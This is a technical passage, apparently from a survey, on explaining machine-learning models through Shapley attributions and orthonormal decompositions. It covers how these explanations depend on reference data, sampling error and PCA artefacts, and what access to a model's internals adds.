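Mase and colleagues compared cohort and baseline Shapley for one of 506 areas around Boston, using boosted trees that predict house prices from 13 features. The model predicted a price of $28,380 for this area and $13,430 for a baseline with average feature values. Baseline Shapley ranked the crime rate first, while cohort Shapley ranked it among the least important features. Mase and colleagues attribute the difference to a made-up area that combined a high crime rate with many large housing lots. No area in the data had this combination, and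 the model's prediction of $14,170 for the made-up area was unreliable.

The two methods also gave different results for the share of large lots. Baseline Shapley gave this feature a value of zero because the model hardly used it, if at all. Cohort Shapley ranked it among the top three because areas with large lots tend to have fewer low-status residents, and the model did use the share of low-status residents. Neither result is wrong, but someone reading only the cohort values might think the model relies on lot size.

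Cohort Shapley doesn't query the model, so it could run on the stored COMPAS predictions. However, its results depend on the definition of similarity. With many features, a cohort may contain only a few inputs, or just the target itself, and then its average is a poor estimate.

### Speed and fidelity: STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Ko, 2025) tested whether an analyst could obtain functions for features and pairs of features as quickly as ordinary attributions. The method builds flexible functions for each feature and for selected pairs, removes the constant and single-feature effects from each pair's functions, and fits all the coefficients by least squares. The analyst can then divide each interaction equally between its two features to get a single number per feature.

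Ko compared STRIDE with TreeSHAP on random forests trained on ten datasets, running each test on a laptop with ten random seeds. Half of the datasets appear below. Rank agreement is 1 if the two methods order the features identically and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Data | Features | STRIDE | TreeSHAP | Variance reproduced by STRIDE | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 0.55 s | 5.33 s | 93% | 0.96 |
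| Diabetes | 10 | 0.04 s | 0.12 s | 99% | 0.75 |
| Credit default | 23 | 1.61 s | 11.68 s | 99% | 0.95 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.07 s | 0.04 s | 99.9% | 0.74 |
| Release years of songs | 90 | 72.6 s | 169.0 s | 81% | 0.55 |

STRIDE was faster on nine of the ten datasets. In the full results, the median speed-up is 2.8 and the average share of variance reproduced is 95% (the abstract gives 3.0 and 93%). TreeSHAP's attributions always add up to the exact output, so STRIDE gains part of its speed by giving up some accuracy. Ko attributes the low agreement for songs to unstable attributions, but STRIDE also missed 19% of the variance on that dataset.

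The functions made it possible to test the effect of removing the most important interaction from the house-price model, which attributions alone don't allow. Removing it reduced the share of variance the model explained in real prices by 2.3 percentage points. The experiments compared STRIDE only with TreeSHAP and used only random forests, so they don't show how STRIDE compares with other methods or how well it works on neural networks. Its theory also assumes that features are independent.

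### How much do interactions matter? InstaSHAP

Enouen and Liu propose checking Shapley values by training an additive model, which contains only single-feature effects, on the same data. If this model is much less accurate than the original, interactions are probably important, and Shapley values may hide them.

The check used three datasets. For the bird dataset, each feature was a patch of a photograph, and the version with interactions combined patches in 3 × 3 blocks. Lower figures are better for bike rentals, and higher figures for the other tasks.

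| Task | Neural network | Additive model | Additive model plus interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (relative squared error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird families (accuracy) | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

For bikes and trees, a simpler model with a few interactions matched the network, so an analyst could use it instead of explaining the network. For birds, even the blocks left a large gap. Enouen and Liu take this as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies the network, though they acknowledge that a better additive design might narrow the gap.

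Passing the check doesn't guarantee a clear explanation. The model that outputs x₁ is additive, yet conditional Shapley gave 0.3 to a correlated feature that the model ignores. Enouen and Liu acknowledge this problem in their theorems, which show that some additive models still have interactions in the conditional decomposition when features are correlated.

InstaSHAP trains additive models by hiding random groups of features and switching off every component that involves a hidden feature. The trained components give approximate Shapley values in one run. On artificial data with ten features, its estimates were more accurate than those of FastSHAP, which trains an ordinary neural network to predict Shapley values.

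### Why the winner depends on the test: NObSP

In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) ran two tests, and a different method did best in each. NObSP (Nonlinear Oblique Subspace Projections) finds a function for each input feature of a neural network and leaves the interactions between features in a residual. It runs the network with one feature at its real value and the others at zero, then uses oblique projections to remove the overlap between features. It also uses the activations of the layer before the output, so it isn't a black-box method.

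The first test used 1,000 artificial records generated from a known formula:

y = |x₁| + x₂³ + e^x₃ + sin(2x₄) + noise

A fifth feature had no effect. Caicedo and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the records and compared each method's contributions with the true functions on the rest. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. In the second test, they used nine real datasets, set each feature to its average, and checked whether the features with the largest attributions changed the prediction most. The score for this test, called faithfulness, is also at most 1.

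| Measure | NObSP | KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the true functions | 0.989 | 0.966 | 0.922 |
| Average size of the unused feature's attribution | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Share of the network's variance reproduced | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Average faithfulness on nine datasets | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

NObSP won the first test. Integrated Gradients had the highest faithfulness on eight datasets, and all three methods scored 1 on the ninth.

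The formula in the first test has no interactions between features. If the network had learned it perfectly, exact versions of all three methods would have found the same functions, apart from constants. The differences therefore come from estimation errors and from spurious interactions that the network learned. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients divide these interactions among the features, because their attributions must add up to the output. NObSP can leave them out, which helps it recover the original functions, but it then reproduces less of the network's output.

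The second test similarly favours Integrated Gradients, because that method measures the change from an average input and the test also replaces features with their averages. Caicedo and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure is neutral. A third test, on the real datasets, compared pairs of records that differed mainly in one feature. NObSP did best on two datasets and KernelSHAP on most of the others.

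Mase and colleagues argue that a contest can't settle which attribution method is best, because the methods define importance differently and no agreed true values exist to check them against. Once the analyst has decided which quantity matters, a contest can still show which method estimates it most accurately.

### The case for attributions

One number per feature is enough for many purposes. For the earlier AND of ten features, the Shapley values are all about 0.1 when every feature is +1. These ten equal numbers are easier to understand than 1,024 functional ANOVA components. Shapley values also add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so a person refused a loan can see each feature's share of that difference.

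Attributions also remain practical with thousands of features. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and over 11 billion pairs, far too many for a decomposition to list. Integrated Gradients can calculate an attribution for every value from a few dozen gradient evaluations, and the analyst can display the result as a heat map. For black-box image models, *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) develops a heat-map method based on Sobol indices that took half the computing time of the best existing methods.

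Fel also tested attribution methods with users. Heat maps were good enough for finding biases in simple cases but gave little help in complex ones, possibly because a heat map shows which parts of the input affect the model's output but not what the model detects there.

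## How much do the components depend on the reference dataset?

A decomposition describes a model and a reference dataset together. Changing the dataset can change the components completely, even if the model stays the same.

### One model, two datasets

Suppose the model is f(x) = x² and we have two reference datasets, one with inputs spread evenly from -1 to 1 and the other from 0 to 2.

| | Inputs from -1 to 1 | Inputs from 0 to 2 |
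|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output | 0.089 | 1.422 |
| Orthonormal linear function | √3x | √3(x - 1) |
| Its coefficient | 0 | 1.155 |
| Variance explained by a straight line | 0% | 93.75% |
| Variance left for the curve | 100% | 6.25% |

On the first dataset, the outputs on the left mirror those on the right, so the best-fitting line is flat. On the second, the output only rises, and the line 2x - 2/3 follows it closely. Both results are correct. The curve contributes a variance of 0.089 in both cases, but the second dataset adds a large linear trend.

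The shift also breaks orthonormality. The functions 1 and √3x are orthonormal on the first dataset, but on the second their inner product is 1.73 and the average square of √3x is 4. Multiplying the output by each function and averaging gives 1.33 and 3.46, whose squares add up to 13.8, far more than the average squared output of 3.2. An analyst who moves to new inputs therefore has to rebuild the basis before treating squared coefficients as shares of the average squared output.

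Changing the reference dataset can also change the order of the principal functions. The earlier classifier that counts positive features had a component of 0.495 for whether the two features agree and one of 0.445 for which way they agree, assuming that they agree in half of the inputs. If they agreed in 70%, the first component would be 0.481, because the input would account for 0.103 of the variance of 0.214 in the label score that marks a count of one. The second would be 0.497, because the input would account for 0.343 of the variance of 0.690 in the label score that is +1 for a count of two, 0 for one and -1 for zero. The second component would therefore become the leading one.

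### Sampling error

The coefficients are exact for the reference inputs, but these inputs are usually a sample from a larger population, and another sample would give slightly different coefficients. Each coefficient is an average over the n reference inputs, so its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For x² on inputs from -1 to 1, the linear coefficient should be 0, with a typical error of about 0.037 for 100 random inputs and 0.0037 for 10,000. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar rule of thumb for averages: 100 points for a relative error of 10%, and 10,000 for 1%.

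Larger bases need more inputs. Cohen, Davenport and Leviatan (2011), in *On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations*, show that the number depends on K, the highest value that the sum of squared basis functions takes at any possible input. Their theorem limits the risk that the sample badly misjudges the size of some combination of the m basis functions, with an average square more than 50% too high or too low. The risk is at most

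2m × e^(-0.108n/K)

Ten functions that each mark one of ten equally common groups have K = 10, and about 700 inputs reduce this limit to 1%. Ten polynomials of an evenly spread feature have K = 100 and need about 7,000 inputs, because polynomials grow large near the edges of the feature's range, which gives the few inputs there a strong influence. These sample sizes are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work. For such polynomials, Xu and Zhang (2024) prove in *Stability of Least Squares Approximation under Random Sampling* that the required sample grows roughly as m², so doubling the number of polynomials requires about four times as many inputs.

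### Why an exact fit explains nothing

A basis of n independent functions fits any n outputs exactly, and smaller bases also fit noise. If the analyst randomly shuffles the outputs among 101 inputs, the constant function and 50 others still reproduce half of the variance on average.

The problem remains even when the outputs contain no noise. For example, the smooth function 1/(1 + 25x²) lies between 0 and 1. A polynomial of degree ten can match it exactly at 11 evenly spaced inputs from -1 to 1, but near x = 0.94 the polynomial is wrong by 1.9.

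The analyst can detect this failure by computing the coefficients on one part of the data and measuring the residual on the rest. For an SVD, the analyst takes the output directions from the first part, projects the remaining outputs onto them and measures the residual.

### Components that rotate between samples

Two samples can give similar residuals but quite different singular vectors. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors within the plane they span is an equally good answer. If the values are nearly equal, sampling error largely determines the rotation.

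Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient version of the standard bound. Let C be the covariance matrix of the outputs in the population and Ĉ the one in the sample. The eigenvalues of Ĉ are the variances along the SVD's output directions, or the squared singular values divided by n. The angle θ between a true direction and its estimate satisfies

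sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ - C‖ / gap

Here ‖Ĉ - C‖ is the largest error in the variance along any direction, and the gap is the distance from the direction's true eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue.

Suppose a model has two uncorrelated outputs with variances 1.05 and 0.95, so the gap is 0.1. In a sample of 2,500 inputs, the outputs might easily have a covariance of 0.02 by chance. The bound then allows a rotation of up to 24°, and the actual rotation is 11°. If the variances were 1.5 and 0.5, the same covariance would rotate the directions by only 1°.

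Climate scientists face the same problem when they extract patterns from weather records. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, estimate the typical angle, in radians, as √r / [(1 - r)√n], where r is the smaller eigenvalue divided by the larger. In degrees, this gives:

| Ratio of eigenvalues | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
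|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8° | 3° | 1° |
| 0.8 | 26° | 8° | 3° |
| 0.9 | Too large for the formula | 17° | 5° |

The formula assumes independent inputs, so many near-copies of the same record count for less than their number suggests.

A low residual doesn't show that the individual components are stable, because rotating the retained components among themselves leaves the residual unchanged. Gille, in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, recommends treating components with nearly equal variance as a coupled pair. The plane they span may be stable even if neither direction is, so the analyst can keep or drop the two together but shouldn't interpret them separately.

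### How much do explanations change in practice?

*RelShap* (2026) argues that the reference data hardly matters as long as it has the same distribution as the training data. Recent experiments with Shapley values suggest that this is true only for large samples. Like coefficients, these values depend on averages over reference inputs, although most Shapley methods also create artificial inputs.

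Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026) kept the model and the input fixed and redrew the reference sample five times. For a neural network predicting loan delinquency from ten features, the three most important features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 reference inputs and in 19% with 1,600. With 100 inputs, even the top feature differed in 43% of pairs. On two smaller datasets, it differed in 4% and 6%. Hwang and colleagues caution that their design doesn't separate the reference sample from every other source of randomness.

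The importance values changed little, but several features had similar values, so small changes reordered them. Small changes can also reorder components with similar singular values.

Other studies report a wide range of results:

- For a rule-based model in *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, redrawing 30 reference cases gave an average rank correlation of 0.59. Two top-ten lists typically shared about six features.
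- For a hospital monitoring system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, average agreement on the top five features rose from 0.776 with 25 reference inputs to 0.869 with 100, then barely improved.
- For a staff turnover model in *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, the rank correlation was 0.94 with 200 reference inputs, even though the network was partly retrained each time. This ranking averaged over many predictions, which makes it more stable than the explanation of a single one.

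A better-chosen sample can make explanations more accurate and consistent. Baniecki and colleagues select a small subset whose averages closely match those of the full dataset, which reduced the error of Shapley-based explanations by 20–45% compared with random subsets of the same size. In the loan experiment, this method lowered disagreement about the top feature from 43% to 32%. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) reduced variability by about 36% for a medical clinic by choosing reference inputs similar to the case being explained, but the explanation then compares the case with similar cases instead of typical ones.

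An explanation can be stable but inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the reference data with 100 cluster centres, which gave nearly the same explanation every time. For a decision tree on the loan data, however, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

### Behaviour missing from the data

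If a lender's model rejects every applicant from one small town, but the reference dataset contains nobody from that town, the decomposition is the same as for a model without that rule. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that affects one input in 1,000, and a sample of 3,000 still has a 5% chance. Missing inputs can also cause the NLSVD to underestimate gains.

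A decomposition may miss a rare rule even if the reference dataset includes a few examples of it. If a rule changes a yes-or-no output on one input in 1,000, the mean squared change is only 0.001, while the variance of an evenly split output is 0.25. A decomposition could therefore reproduce 99% of the variance and still miss the rule entirely. The problem is milder for the hospital system, where 4.4% of records contain the medical event of interest, so a random reference sample of 100 would include four or five such records.

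Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, show that a simplification can fail on new kinds of input. They trained small language models to match brackets, then used an SVD of 1,000 training sequences to simplify the models' internal vectors. With only four dimensions, the simplified models made nearly all the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, they often made different predictions from the originals, which were still almost perfect.

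Friedman and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to complete Java code. After they simplified one part of a model, it agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in other programming languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no clear drop, so not every change in the data reduces agreement. These experiments required access to the models' internals, but an SVD of outputs also keeps only the patterns prominent in its reference data.

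### The opposite risk: artificial inputs

An analyst who can query the model could fill these gaps with artificial inputs, but the outputs may mean little. *Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier for particle jets, the sprays of particles that form in high-energy collisions. Changing a jet's measurements independently can produce a jet that violates conservation of energy. The classifier was not trained on such jets, so its outputs for them are more or less random.

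The SLISE method uses only real inputs. It finds a linear model that matches the black box at the input of interest and stays within a chosen error on as many other real inputs as possible. The explanation still depends on which inputs the analyst supplies. For an image of a handwritten 2, reducing the dataset to 2s and 3s shifted the explanation away from the left of the image, where both digits are mostly blank, and towards the centre and right, where they differ.

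Artificial inputs are still useful for testing a specific idea. The explanation for the 2 emphasised the horizontal stroke at the bottom, so Björklund and colleagues drew an image containing only that stroke. The classifier gave it a 66% probability of being a 2. Artificial inputs are also necessary to find out how a model responds to inputs an attacker might invent. But including them in the reference dataset would give them weight in every coefficient, so it is safer to analyse them separately.

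### Checks on a decomposition

Resampling measures how much the components vary by chance. A few hundred times, the analyst draws n inputs from the reference dataset with replacement and repeats the decomposition. This needs no new queries, because the outputs are already known. An SVD can reverse a component's sign or swap two components, so the analyst has to match components across runs before comparing them. If two components keep mixing, the analyst should compare the planes they span instead. Resampling can't reveal behaviour that is missing from the reference dataset, since every new sample contains only the original inputs.

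Held-out residuals show whether the components also fit inputs that weren't used to compute them. Related records, such as several visits by one patient, should stay on the same side of the split, or the residual will look too small. Cohen and colleagues mention that a separate validation sample can also help choose how many functions to keep. An analyst who does this needs a third set of inputs to measure fidelity at the end.

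A held-out sample from the same source has the same gaps as the original, so the analyst also needs a second reference set, for example from a later year or another hospital. The analyst first applies the old formula to the new inputs without refitting it. For example, the line 2x - 2/3 misses 6.25% of the variance of x² on inputs from 0 to 2, but on inputs from -1 to 1 its average squared error is about 27 times the variance. The analyst then repeats the decomposition on the second set. If the old formula still fits but the shares of variance have changed, the difference comes from the inputs. If the old formula no longer fits, it misses part of the model's behaviour on the new inputs.

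## Do the components show how the model reaches its predictions?

The components alone do not show how the model reaches its predictions. Their sum reproduces the model's outputs, but many internal procedures can produce the same outputs. For example, a program could compute AND by multiplying two features coded as 0 and 1, by taking the smaller of them, or by looking up the answer in a four-row table. None of these programs adds up four terms, yet all three have the decomposition ¼(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the same features recoded as −1 and 1.

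### Different computations with the same outputs

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small neural networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the output for every input. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks through an open-ended search. The other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. If the reference dataset contains every pixel, the two networks have identical decompositions.

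The two networks work very differently inside. The evolved network comes close to representing each regularity once and keeping unrelated ones separate, while the trained network splits regularities into disconnected pieces and mixes these with others. Altering the weights changes the evolved network's picture in much more meaningful ways than the trained network's. A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), links the better-organised kind of network to retaining old abilities during new training. An analyst therefore can't tell from a decomposition of the outputs how a model will respond to further training.

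*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of input-output testing can tell some pairs of networks apart. In the paper's example, one network has four noisy units connected in loops, and the other passes its signal along a chain. At a chosen delay after the input, both give every output with the same probability. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four does so in about four.

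Ordinary training also produces such differences. He et al. examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a test task. In another, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. The accuracies were 99% and 97%, so the two models behave similarly but not identically. A decomposition of their probabilities might reveal some difference, but it wouldn't show how many heads carry the answer.

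Whether two networks work "the same way" also depends on how much detail the comparison includes. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similar networks trained to add numbers on a clock face (8 + 6 = 2) can use two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, which is based on a theorem about recovering a number from its remainders.

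Many audits don't require knowing the mechanism. An auditor may want to know whether a lender's model approves fewer applicants from one group, how much of the variation in its scores is related to age, or which of two classifiers better separates two labels. The answers are the same for any two models with the same outputs on the reference dataset. The mechanism matters if the auditor asks whether a model that behaves well contains a hidden harmful rule, or how editing the model will change it.

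### When the real causes are correlated

Even if a model works by adding up a few functions, an orthonormal decomposition may return different ones. Replacing any orthonormal pair φ₁ and φ₂ with (φ₁ + φ₂)/√2 and (φ₁ - φ₂)/√2 gives another orthonormal pair and leaves the residual unchanged. Sampling error can cause such rotations, but even unlimited data would not determine which pair to choose.

Suppose a model has two separate parts, one of which outputs x₁ and the other x₂. On the ten correlated inputs used earlier, the SVD of these outputs gives:

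| x₁ | x₂ | Weight | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.4 | 1.12 | 0 |
| +1 | -1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.24 |
| -1 | +1 | 0.1 | 0 | -2.24 |
| -1 | -1 | 0.4 | -1.12 | 0 |

φ₁ is proportional to x₁ + x₂ and accounts for 80% of the variance. φ₂ is proportional to x₁ - x₂ and accounts for the rest. An analyst might conclude that the model mainly measures what the two features have in common, but no part of the model computes a sum or a difference. Choosing another orthonormal basis can't solve the problem. The inner product of x₁ and x₂ is 0.6, so no orthonormal set contains both.

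Climate scientists have the same difficulty with weather patterns. Shields, DeSantis and colleagues list the mixing of physical signals as a limitation of orthogonal patterns in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*. Rotating the patterns can make them more local and easier to interpret, but the choice of rotation is subjective and the patterns are no longer orthogonal. Independent component analysis instead looks for statistically independent, non-Gaussian sources. It wouldn't recover x₁ and x₂ here either, because they are correlated.

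### Artefacts of principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA), which is the SVD of a centred table, can produce patterns that look like processes that don't exist. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's finding that PCA can produce waves from signals that don't oscillate. This happens when the signals are smooth or are shifted copies of each other. Dyer and Kording also show three scatter plots with the same principal components: a single cloud of points, several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

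An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of shifts. Suppose many neurons respond with the same bell-shaped pulse z(t), but some respond slightly earlier than others. For a small shift τ,

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the pulse. PCA therefore finds the pulse itself and a second component shaped like its slope, which is positive while the pulse rises and negative while it falls. A third component resembles the slope of the slope. The neurons still carry only one signal.

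The drainage simulator described earlier, which outputs the flow at 601 points in time, could produce similar artefacts. If its parameters changed only the arrival time of a flood, the SVD would still find several components. The first two functions of the input would be roughly proportional to τ, the arrival time's difference from its average, and to τ² minus its average. These two functions are uncorrelated if early and late arrivals are equally common at every distance from the average, but the first completely determines the second, so the two components would reflect a single cause.

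Geneticists made a similar mistake when they interpreted waves in PCA maps of human genes as traces of particular migrations. PCA generally produces such waves from data that vary smoothly across a map. Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, tested PCA on colours as well as human genetic data and concluded that an analyst can easily steer the results towards a desired outcome.

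The problem also affects studies of models. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the outputs of transformers saved at different points in training. Random drift alone would give smooth, looping curves with apparent turning points, so the paper treats its trend as meaningful only because the transformers' errors on unfamiliar inputs show the same trend. An analyst who decomposes a model's outputs can likewise compare the components with a measurement that wasn't used to compute them.

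### Rules that fix the components

An analyst can remove most of the freedom in choosing components by adding a rule. Ordering components by variance fixes the SVD, apart from the signs, if no two variances are equal. Functional ANOVA ties each component to particular features, which rules out rotations that mix them. These rules make results comparable between analysts, but they are conventions, and the model's computation may not match them.

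The list of features is itself a convention. Suppose the dataset for the original AND model recorded x₁ and whether the two features agree, w = x₁x₂, instead of x₁ and x₂. The same model would then be

AND = ¼ (1 + x₁ + w + x₁w)

The effect of x₂ has become an interaction, and the old interaction has become the effect of a single feature. The model's outputs haven't changed, so whether we say it relies on an interaction depends partly on how someone chose to record the data.

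### Are orthogonal terms easier to understand?

A component may also mean nothing to the person reading it. Kimura and Tanaka (2020), in *New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue for orthogonal terms. They define a model's "human predictability" as how easily a person can predict the change in its output when someone alters the model. They then compare writing a function of one feature between -1 and 1 as a sum of ordinary powers, of Legendre polynomials, or of waves in a Fourier series.

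Kimura and Tanaka rank ordinary powers last because the terms overlap. For evenly spread inputs, x² and x⁴ have a correlation of 0.96, so raising the weight of x⁴ has much the same effect as raising the weight of x², and it also raises the mean output. Raising the weight of a non-constant Legendre polynomial leaves the mean and the coefficients of the other Legendre polynomials unchanged. The Fourier and Legendre bases are both orthogonal, but Kimura and Tanaka rank the Fourier series highest because people can picture a wave of a given frequency more easily than a Legendre polynomial.

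The ranking is a judgement that they didn't test on people. Their experiments used a neural network that recognises 40 facial attributes, such as smiling or black hair. Removing internal channels with similar roles harmed accuracy less than removing random ones, and adjusting the network's attention masks made it more robust to noisy images. Neither experiment measured whether anyone could predict these effects, or compared orthogonal terms with overlapping ones. Their definition also concerns changes to the model, whereas a black-box analyst can change only the decomposition. To test the argument directly, researchers could show people the same function written in each of the three ways and ask them to predict the effect of changing one coefficient.

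An analyst can choose functions that readers already understand, such as x₁x₂ for "the two features agree". The sum then usually needs more terms, because the functions that reproduce the outputs in the fewest terms may have no simple description.

### What access to internals adds

An analyst with access to a network's internals can build the functions from quantities that the network computes. Ma, Guo and Fattahi (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of Gradient Descent*, did this for image classifiers whose last layer computes weighted sums of internal features ψ(x). After training, they used an SVD to combine these features into functions that are orthonormal over the data. They then computed each function's coefficient in the network's output at every stage of training.

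With several architectures and training algorithms, the five largest coefficients rose almost steadily during training and then levelled off. In a randomly chosen orthonormal basis, the coefficients stayed between -0.04 and 0.06 and fluctuated without a clear pattern. The random basis is an easy comparison, though, because the other basis comes from the finished network, so its leading coefficients would be expected to end up large. The steadiness of the rise is more informative. It suggests that these functions are a natural way to describe what the network learns over time, but it doesn't show how the network computes them.

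Researchers can study those steps by removing parts of a network and observing the effect. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in a layer's input and adds to one direction in its output. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed about 205 of them on average at each position in a text. The pieces aren't orthonormal, and a weight matrix can have more of them than it has rows or columns.

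Bushnaq and colleagues call accurate outputs "necessary (though not sufficient)" for a decomposition to reflect the mechanism. They also require that removing any combination of the unneeded pieces leaves the output unchanged. Removing them all at once is a weaker test, because two pieces might cancel. This happens in the AND model at (+1, -1), where the x₁ term is ¼ and the x₂ term is -¼. Removing both leaves the output at 0, but removing only one changes it.

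The table shows the language model's prediction error under different kinds of removal. The last column gives the share of the original training that would produce an equally good model.

| Version of the model | Error | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces kept | 2.94 | 12% |

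The decomposition failed a harder test, in which an algorithm searched for the most damaging way to weaken the unneeded pieces. After 20 search steps, the weakened model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.8 on a standard scale. After 320 steps the difference was 40, compared with 67 when all the decomposed weights were set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but these results show that the pieces are only an approximate account of the mechanism. The researchers understood some pieces well enough to rewrite how the model predicts emoticons, which is a kind of evidence that decomposing outputs can't provide.

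*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) also uses removal as a test. It measures how much each internal channel of an image classifier contributes to the output, rather than how active the channel is, and looks for groups of channels that contribute together. Removing the 2% of channels most involved in recognising black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy on those images but mostly preserved accuracy on other classes. Groups based on contributions identified the important channels more reliably than groups based on activity.

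Internal access doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits (subsets of a network) could reproduce the same behaviour, and that several algorithms could match the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this is unavoidable when an explanation may use any level of abstraction. Incomplete access can also hide differences between mechanisms. In one of the four-unit networks that He and colleagues studied, very different mechanisms produced identical data when a single unit was left unrecorded.

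It is easier to establish narrower claims, such as that a set of at most three attention heads is enough for a task. He and colleagues developed a test that keeps intervening on the network until the evidence is strong enough, with a fixed limit on the risk of accepting a false claim. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, it confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits. By contrast, simple estimates from 100 prompts accepted false claims 38% of the time when the true value was close to the threshold. Confirming that one set of heads is enough doesn't rule out that another set would be too.
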